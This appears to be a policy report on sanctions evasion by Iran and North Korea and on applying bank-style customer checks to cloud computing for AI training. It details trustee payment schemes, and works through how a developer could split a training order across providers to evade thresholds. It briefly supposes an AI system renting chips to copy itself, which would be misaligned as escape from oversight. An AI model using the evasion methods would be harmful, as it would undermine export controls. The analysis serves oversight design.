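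Between January 2025 and June 2026, one agency, MOD 346428, imported rocket propellants, explosives, weapons components and trucks that can carry missile launchers. The goods came by land, sea and air, and the records often listed China, Russia or Germany as their origin. Deliveries in the first half of 2026 included tonnes of explosives and $1.9 million worth of detonators. The end users included the unit that runs Iran's ballistic missile programme.

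For 97 percent of the shipments they reviewed, the import data recorded settlement "without currency transfer". This doesn't mean that nobody paid or that no bank was involved. Iranian trade rules have long had such a category for importers who pay with money they already hold abroad, and ordinary businesses use it too. A typical purchase would work like this:

1. A front company sells Iranian oil to a foreign buyer and keeps the proceeds in a bank account outside Iran.
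2. An agency in Tehran orders rocket-fuel ingredients through a "trustee", a trusted businessman or shell company abroad.
3. The trustee pays the supplier from the foreign account.
4. The supplier ships the goods, and Iranian customs records the import as needing no currency transfer.

A conventional payment from Iran would pass through several banks that could recognize it as Iranian and refuse it. In this arrangement, the supplier's bank may see only a payment from a trading company in the same city. If both companies are in China and use renminbi, the payment need not pass through New York or cross a border. The FATF asks countries to forbid new correspondent relationships with Iranian banks, but the trustee doesn't need one. Name screening also fails if neither the agency nor its trustee is on a list. One unfinished item in Iran's action plan would make its banks attach full payer details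 to wire transfers, but this would not affect a payment that never passes through those banks.

The scheme's weak point is the trustee's account, where a bank could still catch the payment by investigating who owned the company, why oil money was paying for chemicals and where the goods were going. Such checks take considerable work when the customer looks local. They also depend on supervisors in the countries where trustees bank, and China does not recognize the restored UN sanctions. North Korea's bankers abroad use a similar method.

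Iran created most of these agencies in the year after it lost much of its access to foreign banks, which suggests that bank controls had the unintended effect of forcing it to build a parallel system. Running thousands of agencies and trusting middlemen with oil money must cost more than ordinary banking. By 2025, though, Iran could use this system to supply a war. A US Treasury spokeswoman told Reuters that the United States "has severed the regime's economic lifelines", which is hard to reconcile with the import records.

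Some of the investigation's identifications rely on WikiIran, an anonymously run site that publishes leaked documents, though two of the experts Reuters consulted had previously found its data accurate. Reporters cross-checked only some of the roughly 19,000 import records, and many of the goods also have civilian uses. The totals are also uncertain. EconoTimes' *Reuters Links Iran Defense-Linked Agency to $2.3 Billion in Hardware Imports* (2026) notes that Reuters did not reconcile a figure of $2.3 billion for one agency with its total of "at least $2 billion" for the whole network. None of the shipments described were for uranium enrichment, so the findings show how Iran could pay for nuclear parts but not that it did.

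### North Korea's tests and the sanctions that followed

| North Korean step | Response |
|---|---|
| First nuclear test, October 2006 | Resolution 1718 freezes assets |
| Second test, May 2009 | Resolution 1874 urges states to withhold financial services that could help the weapons program |
| Third test, February 2013 | Resolution 2094 makes this mandatory and covers bulk cash |
| Fourth test, January 2016 | Resolution 2270 cuts correspondent accounts |
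| Fifth test, September 2016 | Resolution 2321 caps coal exports and bans financial support for trade |
| First two intercontinental missile tests, July 2017 | Resolution 2371 bans coal, iron and seafood exports |
| Sixth and largest nuclear test, September 2017 | Resolution 2375 bans textile exports and caps fuel imports |
| Longer-range missile test, November 2017 | Resolution 2397 tightens the fuel cap and orders workers home |

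The Security Council tightened sanctions in response to North Korea's tests, so the fact that sanctions and tests increased together doesn't show that sanctions provoked tests. The National Committee on North Korea's *Sanctions Special Report* describes the UN measures before 2016 as targeted and the later ones as nearly comprehensive, so North Korea faced fairly narrow sanctions for its first decade as a nuclear power. The FATF's call for countermeasures in February 2011 came between the second and third nuclear tests and had no visible effect on the timing of later tests.

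By the time the harsh sanctions began, North Korea could make its own bomb material. CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, cites a 2016 estimate by the physicist Siegfried Hecker that North Korea had enough plutonium for six to eight weapons and enough enriched uranium for about 20 more. He thought it could add material for about seven weapons a year. At the start of 2025, SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, put the arsenal at about 50 warheads. The estimates use different methods, but neither suggests that production stopped.

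Scholars have mostly concluded that sanctions failed to slow North Korea's nuclear programme. Peksen (2020), in *Authoritarian Regimes and Economic Sanction Effectiveness*, found no major effect on the programme and argued that the government stayed in power by rewarding supporters and repressing everyone else. Ryder, Ham and Park, who studied the effects on ordinary North Koreans, also see little if any effect on the programme. Both studies are persuasive that sanctions did not stop the programme, but neither can show how many more warheads North Korea would have built without them.

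### Better-paid middlemen

North Korea buys weapons parts through state trading companies, which also handle legal business. *Stopping North Korea, Inc.*, a 2016 Belfer Center study by John Park and Jim Walsh, drew on interviews with North Koreans who had worked in this system and concluded that sanctions had, on balance, made the companies better at buying. As the risks rose, the companies offered larger commissions, which attracted more capable Chinese middlemen. Some North Korean managers also moved to China, where they could deal with suppliers directly.

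A hypothetical example shows how this could weaken the pressure. Suppose a part costs $100,000 and the buyer loses its money if officials seize the shipment. Before sanctions, an ordinary broker charges 2 percent and gets 95 percent of shipments through, so each delivered part costs about $107,000. Enforcement then cuts that broker's success rate to 50 percent, which would raise the cost to $204,000. But the buyer can switch to a professional who charges 20 percent and gets 90 percent of shipments through, which brings the cost to about $133,000. Enforcement has then raised the cost by a quarter instead of nearly doubling it. Park and Walsh make a stronger claim, that the middlemen they describe could also obtain goods the old brokers couldn't.

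Asia Society's *The Sanctions Paradox* (2016) summarizes a lecture in which Park used the term "sanction paradox" because the weapons programs had improved while sanctions increased. The sanctions may not have caused the improvement, since engineers also learn from practice. People who have left North Korea can only describe the system as it was when they worked there, before the sanctions of 2016 and 2017.

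A 2014 post on the blog One Free Korea, *John S. Park of the Harvard Kennedy School thinks North Korea has*, answered an earlier version of the argument. It accepted that North Korea had become better at evasion but pointed out that al-Qaeda and the Medellín cartel also had clever money launderers, and that the US Treasury had been effective against both once it investigated properly. This point has some merit, because a middleman who can move dollars also has accounts and property to lose. In September 2016 American prosecutors charged the head of Dandong Hongxiang, a large Chinese trading company, and three colleagues with helping a sanctioned North Korean bank. Chinese police had begun their own investigation. But prosecuting one firm does not stop others from doing the same business, especially if China stops cooperating.

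In *Hard Target* (2017), Stephan Haggard and Marcus Noland argue that North Korea resists sanctions because its leaders can pass the losses on to a population that cannot protest, and because its trading partners don't act together. When Japan and then South Korea cut their trade, China replaced them. Haggard and Noland are not much more hopeful about aid and investment as inducements, because the government steers the benefits to itself and avoids reforms that might weaken its control.

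Events soon after the book's publication partly tested its argument. China enforced the new UN export bans, and its recorded imports from North Korea fell by almost 90 percent in 2018. Kim Jong Un announced a halt to nuclear and long-range missile tests that April and met President Trump in June. At their second summit, in Hanoi in February 2019, North Korea offered to close facilities at Yongbyon if the Security Council lifted the main economic parts of five resolutions from 2016 and 2017. Its focus on those five resolutions suggests that they were hurting its economy.

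Kim's offer at Hanoi did not include giving up his existing warheads, and Trump refused it. Kim had also declared his nuclear force complete before he stopped testing, so he had less need to keep testing. He resumed shorter-range missile tests within three months of Hanoi and tested an intercontinental missile again in 2022. Defenders of sanctions argued in 2018 that the pressure had only become serious two years earlier and needed more time. Eight years have passed since then, although weak enforcement by China and Russia kept the pressure below its maximum for most of that period.

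### Deterring other states

Judging sanctions only by Iran and North Korea could make them look less effective than they are. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that sanctions have succeeded mainly by deterring countries from starting nuclear weapons programmes. In the late 1970s Congress passed laws that made the threat of American sanctions on proliferators credible. This gave leaders whose countries relied on American trade, aid or troops a strong reason not to start a programme. The countries that started anyway mostly depended little on the United States, so sanctions on them usually failed.

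Counting only the sanctions actually imposed can hide a large success through a selection effect, because governments deterred by the threat of sanctions are left out. In a hypothetical case, 20 governments want a bomb. Fifteen depend heavily on the United States and drop the idea because they fear sanctions. Five go ahead, and sanctions stop one of them. The success rate for imposed sanctions would be one in five, even though the threat and the sanctions together had prevented 16 of the 20 programs.

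Nicholas Miller of Brown University tested the theory with data on countries from 1950 to 2000, a new set of sanctions cases, and studies of South Korea and Taiwan, both of which gave up programmes under American pressure. He explains that nearly a dozen countries began programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple did afterward. Countries that depended on the United States were more likely to abstain. In his later book, sanctions ended only 3 of 22 programmes already under way, about the low rate the theory predicts.

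Four scholars debated Miller's book in an *H-Diplo* roundtable (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019). Julia Macdonald noted that governments set up the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricts nuclear exports, in the same decade. She also noted that Miller had little evidence of what leaders thought about sanctions. Matthew Fuhrmann asked whether the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 explained part of the change. Jayita Sarkar doubted that sanctions had done much, since the United States waived them for Pakistan and India when it needed those countries.

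Miller conceded that he needed more evidence from inside governments. His best reply was that export controls cannot easily explain which countries chose not to seek nuclear weapons. No country firmly aligned with the United States has started a weapons program since the late 1970s, while several others have, and controls on nuclear exports should have hindered both groups. This answers Macdonald well, but it doesn't rule out another explanation. Close allies also have American protection, which they might lose by building a bomb, so the threat they face is military as much as economic. The two are hard to separate in South Korea, where around 70 percent of people tell pollsters they want nuclear weapons and the government has both a large export economy and an American alliance to protect.

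The FATF did not contribute to the deterrence that Miller found, whatever its size. That deterrence began a decade before the FATF existed, and the data in his 2014 paper end before the Banco Delta Asia case. The FATF has also never listed a country solely because it had a nuclear weapons program. India and Israel, which both have nuclear weapons, are FATF members. A government considering nuclear weapons today would have good reason to fear American sanctions, but much less reason to fear the FATF.

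### Verdicts on the four effects

The verdicts below cover financial pressure of every kind, including American and UN sanctions.

| Effect | Iran | North Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Less revenue | Large losses, especially in 2012 and after 2018, but little sign that they slowed enrichment. Moderate confidence | Legal exports collapsed after 2017, but warhead production continued. Moderate confidence that the loss slowed it little |
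| Costlier procurement | Higher costs and probably delays to advanced centrifuges, mostly because of export controls. Fairly high confidence on cost, low on the banks' share | Higher commissions, but perhaps more capable buyers. Moderate confidence on cost, low on delay |
| A changed decision | Helped produce the limits of 2013 to 2015, which did not last. Fairly high confidence | Probably encouraged the talks of 2018 and 2019 but did not change the decision to keep nuclear weapons. High confidence on the weapons, low on the talks |
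| Deterrence of other states | Iran's losses could worry a country that lives by trade, but no documented case shows it. Low confidence | Few governments would accept North Korea's isolation, but its survival also shows that a determined one can keep the bomb. Low confidence |

The FATF probably contributed most by raising procurement costs, because its countermeasures gave banks with little American business an extra reason to refuse transactions. This is a guess, and buyers can avoid those banks, as the trustees show. The FATF had the least influence on the nuclear decisions. Iran's negotiators bargained in 2015 over American, EU and UN sanctions, and North Korea's bargained in Hanoi over Security Council resolutions. Neither country offered nuclear limits in exchange for leaving the FATF's blacklist.

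## Whether cloud providers could do for computing power what banks do for money

Developers train the most capable AI models on tens of thousands of specialized chips, which many rent from cloud companies instead of buying. Since 2023 several groups of researchers have proposed that these companies identify their customers, watch for very large orders and refuse some of them, much as banks do with payments. In November 2026 the United States adopted a rule that pushes foreign data centers toward these practices. Customer checks and record-keeping carry over from banking fairly well. But one cloud company's refusal does not lead others to refuse the same customer, as it does among banks, and no list of forbidden customers has the standing of a UN sanctions list.

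### What a provider would do

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed know-your-customer rules for anyone who rents more than a set amount of computing power, measured in operations (single additions or multiplications). A provider can work out the total from the type of chip and the hours it bills for, without looking at the customer's data. The paper suggested setting the threshold at about the amount used to train GPT-4. That training cost an estimated $50 million, so the rules would cover only a handful of customers.

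Above the threshold, a provider would:

- check the customer's registration, directors and board, and identify everyone who controls the company or owns at least 25 percent of it;
- ask what the computing is for and whether the customer will sublet it, and watch for use that doesn't fit the answer;
- keep records of the customers it served and those it turned away;
- report customers that match a high-risk profile, for example because their funding is unclear, they have strong ties to a country of concern, or they want far more computing than today's leading models need;
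- refuse unlicensed companies on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which names foreign firms that need a license for American technology, and cut off anyone the government tells it to.

Most of this comes from banking. Egan and Heim even counted a customer's presence in a country on the FATF's blacklist as a sign of high risk. They preferred these checks to a ban on renting chips to China. They also saw an advantage over controls on chip sales, because a provider can cut off rented computing at any moment but can't recall a chip after it leaves the country.

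An AI system might try to rent chips to copy itself. A provider that required a real legal entity behind every large account would make this harder.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed a larger role for cloud providers. Besides keeping records and protecting models from theft, a provider would verify what customers say about their computing jobs and help enforce the rules on AI developers. For example, it could withhold access to chips until a developer showed that it had notified the government of a large training run, as a bank holds a payment until it sees the invoice. Providers already close accounts, so they could easily cut off a developer, but they cannot yet block one particular model without reading the customer's code or data.

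### Proposals for an international body

If the United States alone had such rules, customers who valued secrecy could move to providers elsewhere. Egan and Heim therefore proposed an intergovernmental body like the FATF to share information about risks and align national standards. They would begin with allies that host many data centers, such as Japan and European countries, and keep the threat of withholding American chips in reserve.

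*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes a more ambitious version. An International AI Organization would certify countries, not companies, by assessing whether each government enforced common standards. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell AI chips to those countries. Losing certification would directly affect a country's trade, whereas the FATF relies mostly on banks' reactions to its lists.

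The design borrows from the FATF and from the UN agencies for aviation and shipping, ICAO and the IMO. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) groups the three because they all monitor whether governments adopt good rules, and sometimes whether governments enforce them. This is less intrusive than sending inspectors into data centers, as the IAEA does with nuclear plants, but it depends on honest and capable national regulators. That dependence is a risk because, in the FATF's experience with asset freezes, most countries had adequate laws but few had good results.

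More recent work is cautious about copying any of these bodies. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) praises how ICAO and the IMO combine standards, audits and accident investigations, but concludes that AI governance "cannot simply replicate existing institutional models". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds the FATF a good match for customer checks and cloud records, because governments could align their domestic rules without a treaty. It says the comparison is limited mainly because a developer with its own chips doesn't need an intermediary.

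A new body would also have to decide how to list countries. If it required consensus, as the FATF does, China could probably keep itself and its partners off the list.

### American law from 2024 to 2026

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The reporting duty came from an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule. In June 2026 two members of Congress introduced a much weaker measure, the Cloud Security Act. It would let cloud companies report suspected misuse voluntarily, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), whereas banks must report their suspicions.

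Export law also had a gap, because a Chinese company could legally rent an American chip that it could not legally buy. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had said in 2009 and 2014 that renting out computing power was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 could have made some cloud providers liable for aiding and abetting if a customer exported a controlled model without a license, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

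In guidance the same month, BIS warned chip exporters and cloud companies that they might need a license if they knew a customer from China or another arms-embargoed country would train a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning was close to the FATF's concern with proliferation, but a provider can rarely know what a model is for.

BIS then issued two narrower measures. The January *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) required Chinese buyers of certain chips to run "rigorous" customer checks against unauthorized remote use. This gave screening duties to companies in the country the controls were meant to restrict. On 31 May, BIS confirmed that the license requirement for advanced chips covers companies headquartered in China and their subsidiaries in any country, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced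 Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate rentals directly. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that BIS could require licenses and impose penalties where remote use of a controlled item posed a "serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden had introduced a Senate version in December 2025. The think tank IAPS argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate text defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. As of mid-November 2026, only the House had passed the bill.

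### The November 2026 rule

BIS issued a rule on 16 November without waiting for the Senate, and the rule took effect three days later. BIS (2026) said it would stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the limits on chip sales.

Under the rule, anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. The embargoed countries include China and all three countries on the FATF's blacklist. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP).

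TPP measures a chip's speed as its operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800. The limit therefore equals the combined TPP of about 760 H100s.

Data centers already above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a license. Those abroad must also identify their end users if they serve companies from the embargoed countries (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026). Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt (Stan, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, 2026).

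The rule still controls chips rather than rentals. It probably doesn't apply to an American data center that rents out chips it bought in the United States, which is one reason the Remote Access Security Act would still matter.

### Are there few enough providers?

Only a few companies provide computing power at the largest scale. Heim and colleagues name Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle, Apple, Meta, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent as the nine leading ones. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide have more than 10 megawatts of capacity, enough for a large training run. American companies own most of these data centers, and only a minority contain AI chips. The FATF's standards, by comparison, have to cover thousands of banks and many other businesses.

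But the number of providers a rule would cover depends on the threshold. Only a few companies can rent out tens of thousands of connected chips, while many smaller ones can offer 760. One of the smaller ones is Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that provides computing power to Chinese customers from data centers in Southeast Asia. US officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. A rule that covers companies of this size is much harder to supervise than one that covers only nine large firms, and even among those nine, three are Chinese and unlikely to cooperate.

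### What providers can see

A cloud provider can learn a good deal about a customer without reading its code. Heim and colleagues list several things a provider can observe, including the number and type of chips, the hours of use, the power they draw, and the traffic between machines. Even a customer that gives a false name can hardly falsify the usage it is billed for.

These records can help distinguish training, in which a model learns from data, from inference, in which people use the finished model. Large-scale training tends to keep thousands of chips busy at a steady rate, with regular bursts of traffic between them and little traffic to the internet. In one study that Heim and colleagues cite, software trained on such records distinguished ten types of AI model with 95 percent accuracy. The test data came from over 3,000 jobs in a research computing center, so accuracy could be lower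 with commercial customers, especially if they tried to disguise their work.

Even 95 percent accuracy could produce many false alarms. Suppose providers run 10,000 large jobs a year, and 20 of them are training runs that the government wants to know about. If the software is right 95 percent of the time about both kinds of job, it catches 19 of the 20 but also flags about 500 other jobs, so fewer than one alert in 25 is correct. Heim and colleagues propose that providers compare the results with customers' own declarations and investigate unclear cases. This seems manageable for 500 large customers with account managers, and it would be easier than reviewing a bank's daily name matches.

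A cloud provider cannot see what a customer's computing job is for. Training a model to design vaccines may look the same from outside as training one to design toxins. Banks had the same difficulty with goods that have both civilian and weapons uses. Egan and Heim also point out that some models that raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons need little computing power, so their scheme would miss them.

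Newer chips have a protected area where a job can run without the provider being able to read it. Heim and colleagues hope customers could use the same hardware to prove a specific fact, such as which data they trained on, without revealing anything else. Such proofs would give regulators more than a bank can offer, but the method needs further development, and a customer with something to hide would have to agree to use it.

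### One order split among three providers

People evade reports on cash transactions above $10,000 by making several smaller deposits, a practice called structuring. A developer could do something similar with computing power.

Suppose providers must check any customer that reaches 10²⁶ operations, and a developer wants to use 1.2 × 10²⁶ without being noticed. Heim and colleagues estimated that reaching 10²⁶ would take about 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34 percent of their top speed. The chip's published top speed for 16-bit numbers, 989 trillion operations per second, gives a lower figure. In 90 days (7,776,000 seconds) each chip performs

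989 × 10¹² × 0.34 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.6 × 10²¹ operations

About 38,000 chips would therefore reach the threshold in 90 days, and the developer needs 46,000.

Egan and Heim suggested warnings when a customer reaches 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. Heim and colleagues proposed also checking whether the customer is using chips fast enough to reach the threshold within the length of a typical training run, here 90 days.

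| How the developer places the order | Share of the threshold each provider sees | 50 percent warning | Speed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46,000 chips at one provider for 90 days | 120% | Day 38 | Caught on day 1 |
| 46,000 chips for 30 days at each of three providers in turn | 40% | Never | Caught on day 1 |
| 16,000, 15,000 and 15,000 chips at three providers at once, for 90 days | 42%, 39% and 39% | Never | Not caught |

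If the developer uses the three providers in turn, it only has to copy the half-trained model from one to the next. Using them at the same time hides the purchase better but makes training harder, because the three sites must keep exchanging data over links much slower than those inside one data center. This is why developers prefer a single connected cluster. Providers also meter data entering and leaving, so heavy, regular traffic to a competitor's data center would be a clue.

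The providers would have to compare customers to be sure of catching the simultaneous order. Egan and Heim warn that American antitrust law may restrict this, since the providers are competitors. They suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest. The method would miss a developer that used three shell companies with different names, unless the providers also compared the real owners.

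It would probably be simpler for every provider to report its large customers to one government office, which could add up each customer's orders. American banks already report large cash transactions to FinCEN.

The November 2026 rule has a similar weakness. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s at each of three unrelated data centers. Each data center would provide about 11.1 million TPP and stay under the limit if it had no other customers from the listed countries, but the company would have almost three times the limit in total. The rule combines the computing power of "linked" data centers, which share work over a network as though they were one, but three competitors with separate systems probably wouldn't count as linked.

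### Would a training threshold keep identifying the leading models?

President Biden's order set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations for most models. A fixed threshold becomes less useful as algorithms improve, because developers can then build equally capable models with less computing power.

Egan and Heim anticipated the problem and recommended regular reviews, which could also lead to a higher threshold if society became better at managing the risks. If the computing needed for a given ability fell by half each year, a threshold of 10²⁶ would have to drop to about 1.25 × 10²⁵ after three years to catch the same models. Each reduction would bring more customers under the scheme, as would faster and cheaper chips. The scheme would gradually lose its main attraction, that it affects very few customers.

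Providers could instead count everything a customer rents. Egan and Heim note that developers may use two to four times as much computing power as the final training run requires, because they also run experiments. A developer whose final run took 4 × 10²⁵ operations might rent enough computing power for 0.8 to 1.6 × 10²⁶ in total. But the total would also include inference, so a customer with a popular app could exceed the threshold without training anything.

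The November rule instead limits computing speed for a particular group of customers. At the rate in the example above, 760 H100s would need more than 12 years to reach 10²⁶ operations. The limit is far too low to single out leading models, but it makes sense if the aim is to stop Chinese companies from renting chips they can't buy.

### Would one refusal spread?

Any bank in a chain of correspondents can stop a payment, and a bank that keeps a risky customer may lose its own account with a bank in New York. Renting computing power usually involves one provider, and sometimes a reseller or the owner of the building. If Amazon refuses a customer, Google may never hear of it, and a customer renting from Amazon doesn't need Google's consent.

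For cloud companies, the nearest equivalent of a correspondent account is access to chips. A cloud company that can't buy from Nvidia will struggle to compete, so it has reason to fear being cut off, much as a foreign bank fears losing access to dollars. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, a month after the Commerce Department asked for its sales records, according to ABC News. The November rule uses the same pressure. Data centers that keep serving covered customers above the limit without a license could "face future export restrictions", according to Morrison Foerster.

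Losing a chip supplier hurts a cloud provider much more slowly than losing a correspondent account hurts a bank. Payments through a closed account stop the same day, but a data center can run its existing chips for years, and the provider may be able to buy more from a smuggler or a Chinese manufacturer. The government was also slow, since it had opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024, whereas the run on Banco Delta Asia took about a week.

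### Who would keep the list, and what would make firms obey?

Compute providers can screen customers against several American lists, including the Entity List and the Treasury's sanctions list, and can check whether a customer is headquartered in an embargoed country, but they have no UN list to use. A provider in China has no reason to apply any of these American checks. Even a government friendly to the United States may hesitate to make its companies enforce a foreign list.

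The headquarters test is harder to evade by changing a company's name, but it depends on knowing the company's ultimate parent. Egan and Heim expected a new American register of company owners, due to start in January 2024, to help identify parents. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted companies formed in the United States, which made the register much less useful for this purpose.

The November rule also has something like a grey list. It requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the seller files reports. According to Stan, countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions and further license requirements. These measures resemble Trager and colleagues' trade penalties, except that a single government decides and no team of foreign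 experts assesses the country beforehand. Governments can still cooperate, as when Singapore's police joined American agents in checking Megaspeed's premises.

Egan and Heim recount that American regulators barely enforced the Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 to 1985, and few banks met its reporting requirements. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 then led to a sharp rise in reports. Egan and Heim recommend that regulators pay employees who report violations and show early on that they will fine compute providers.

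The November rule is less strict than financial sanctions. The Treasury can fine a bank for a sanctions violation it didn't know about, whereas the new rule applies only to those with "knowledge" of how the chips will be used. American export law counts deliberately ignoring warning signs as knowledge, but that is harder to prove than a forbidden payment.

Compute providers also have more to lose than banks do by refusing a customer. A bank can drop a small trading company without much thought. A customer large enough to train a leading model spends tens of millions of dollars, and the provider may own part of the company, as Amazon and Google do with Anthropic. Small fines would not change a provider's decision to keep such a customer, but the threat of losing access to new chips might.

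### Developers and governments with their own chips

Google and Meta train models in their own data centers, so no outside company can refuse them computing power. Heim and colleagues would require such firms to count their internal use as if they were their own customers. This would produce useful records, but each firm would be reporting on itself and would be unlikely to cut off its own access. An independent inspector or a licensing system for developers would be more suitable.

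Governments are even harder to control through cloud providers, because a state that buys or smuggles enough chips can train models without renting computing power. Only chip sellers and customs officers can then block its access. Iran's defense agencies already import restricted goods through middlemen, and a few crates of chips would be easier to hide than rocket propellant. Cloud providers' checks would not cover a private data center, just as the duties of cryptocurrency exchanges do not cover private wallets.

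Strict rules for cloud companies could encourage customers to buy chips instead of renting them. Egan and Heim warned that a complete ban on rentals would push China toward building its own capacity, which American providers could not observe or switch off. This risk is speculative, because China has strong reasons to build that capacity anyway.

### Privacy, surveillance and over-refusal

Customers may object that their provider is also their competitor. Microsoft, Google and Amazon all develop AI models, and could infer from detailed records of a rival's training runs when its next model was due. Providers already hold most of this information for billing and maintenance, but a legal duty to analyze it would give more employees a reason to look. A law could require providers to keep compliance staff apart from their model developers, and could limit routine reports to identities and totals.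 Heim and colleagues acknowledge that some measurements from individual machines might reveal details of a customer's data, so regulators should not ask for them unless they have a specific suspicion.

Foreign governments have another reason to worry, because if an American provider reports large customers to the Commerce Department, the US government would learn what a French ministry or an Indian university is working on. Those customers could switch to a local provider, and Heim and colleagues accept that oversight may make it harder for American companies to sell to foreign public bodies. Providers could instead report to the customer's own government, but that would require an international agreement, which nobody has yet negotiated.

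The objection with the most evidence from banking is that providers could turn away lawful customers. Banks have done this, most notably by refusing lawful payments for medicine for Iran. Some of the warning signs Egan and Heim suggest, such as a director who works with a research institute in a country of concern, could have a similar effect. The signs are meant only to trigger a report, but a provider may turn the customer away to avoid reporting. A start-up with an Iranian-born founder might then lose access without having done anything wrong.

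Egan and Heim reply that only a few rich customers would face the checks. This is convincing for orders worth tens of millions of dollars, because a provider has good reason to investigate such a customer properly, but much less convincing at 760 chips. A small data center in Malaysia that serves a few Chinese firms may find it cheaper to drop them all than to count their chips and apply for a license. Morrison Foerster adds that the rule makes contestable claims about the legality of earlier rentals to Chinese companies. Providers that relied on BIS's 2009 and 2014 opinions now cannot be sure what else the government might reconsider, and banks responded to this kind of uncertainty by refusing too much business.

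Cost is a weaker objection. Financial firms spent an estimated $274 billion worldwide fighting financial crime in 2022, but they had to monitor hundreds of millions of customers. A scheme limited to the largest computing orders would involve monitoring far fewer customers.

### Which functions transfer

| What banks do | The equivalent for compute providers | Does it transfer? |
|---|---|---|
| Identify customers and their owners | Check the same documents for fewer and richer customers | Yes, though shell companies remain a problem |
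| Keep records | Log chips, hours and users | Yes, probably better than in banking |
| Report suspicious activity | Report unusually large orders and high-risk customers | Partly, because providers see scale but not purpose |
| Freeze assets | Suspend the account | Partly, because the customer may have a copy of the model |
| Cut off a bank that serves forbidden customers | Stop selling chips to the provider | Weakly, because old chips keep working |
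| Apply a list that most governments accept | Apply American lists | No, except among governments that agree to use them |

Suspending a cloud account is less powerful than freezing a bank account. Owners can't use a frozen bank balance, but a developer that loses its cloud provider halfway through training can take the latest saved copy of its model elsewhere. If training has already finished, the model still exists after the account is suspended.

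Know-your-customer rules seem worth adopting for the largest orders, mainly so that governments know who is training which models and can ask questions early. They could also stop a terrorist group, a criminal or a runaway AI system from openly renting a large cluster. They would do little against a determined state, because a government that wanted to train a dangerous model could buy chips through the same kind of front companies that already buy its missile parts. Nor did Iran or North Korea need rented AI chips to enrich uranium.
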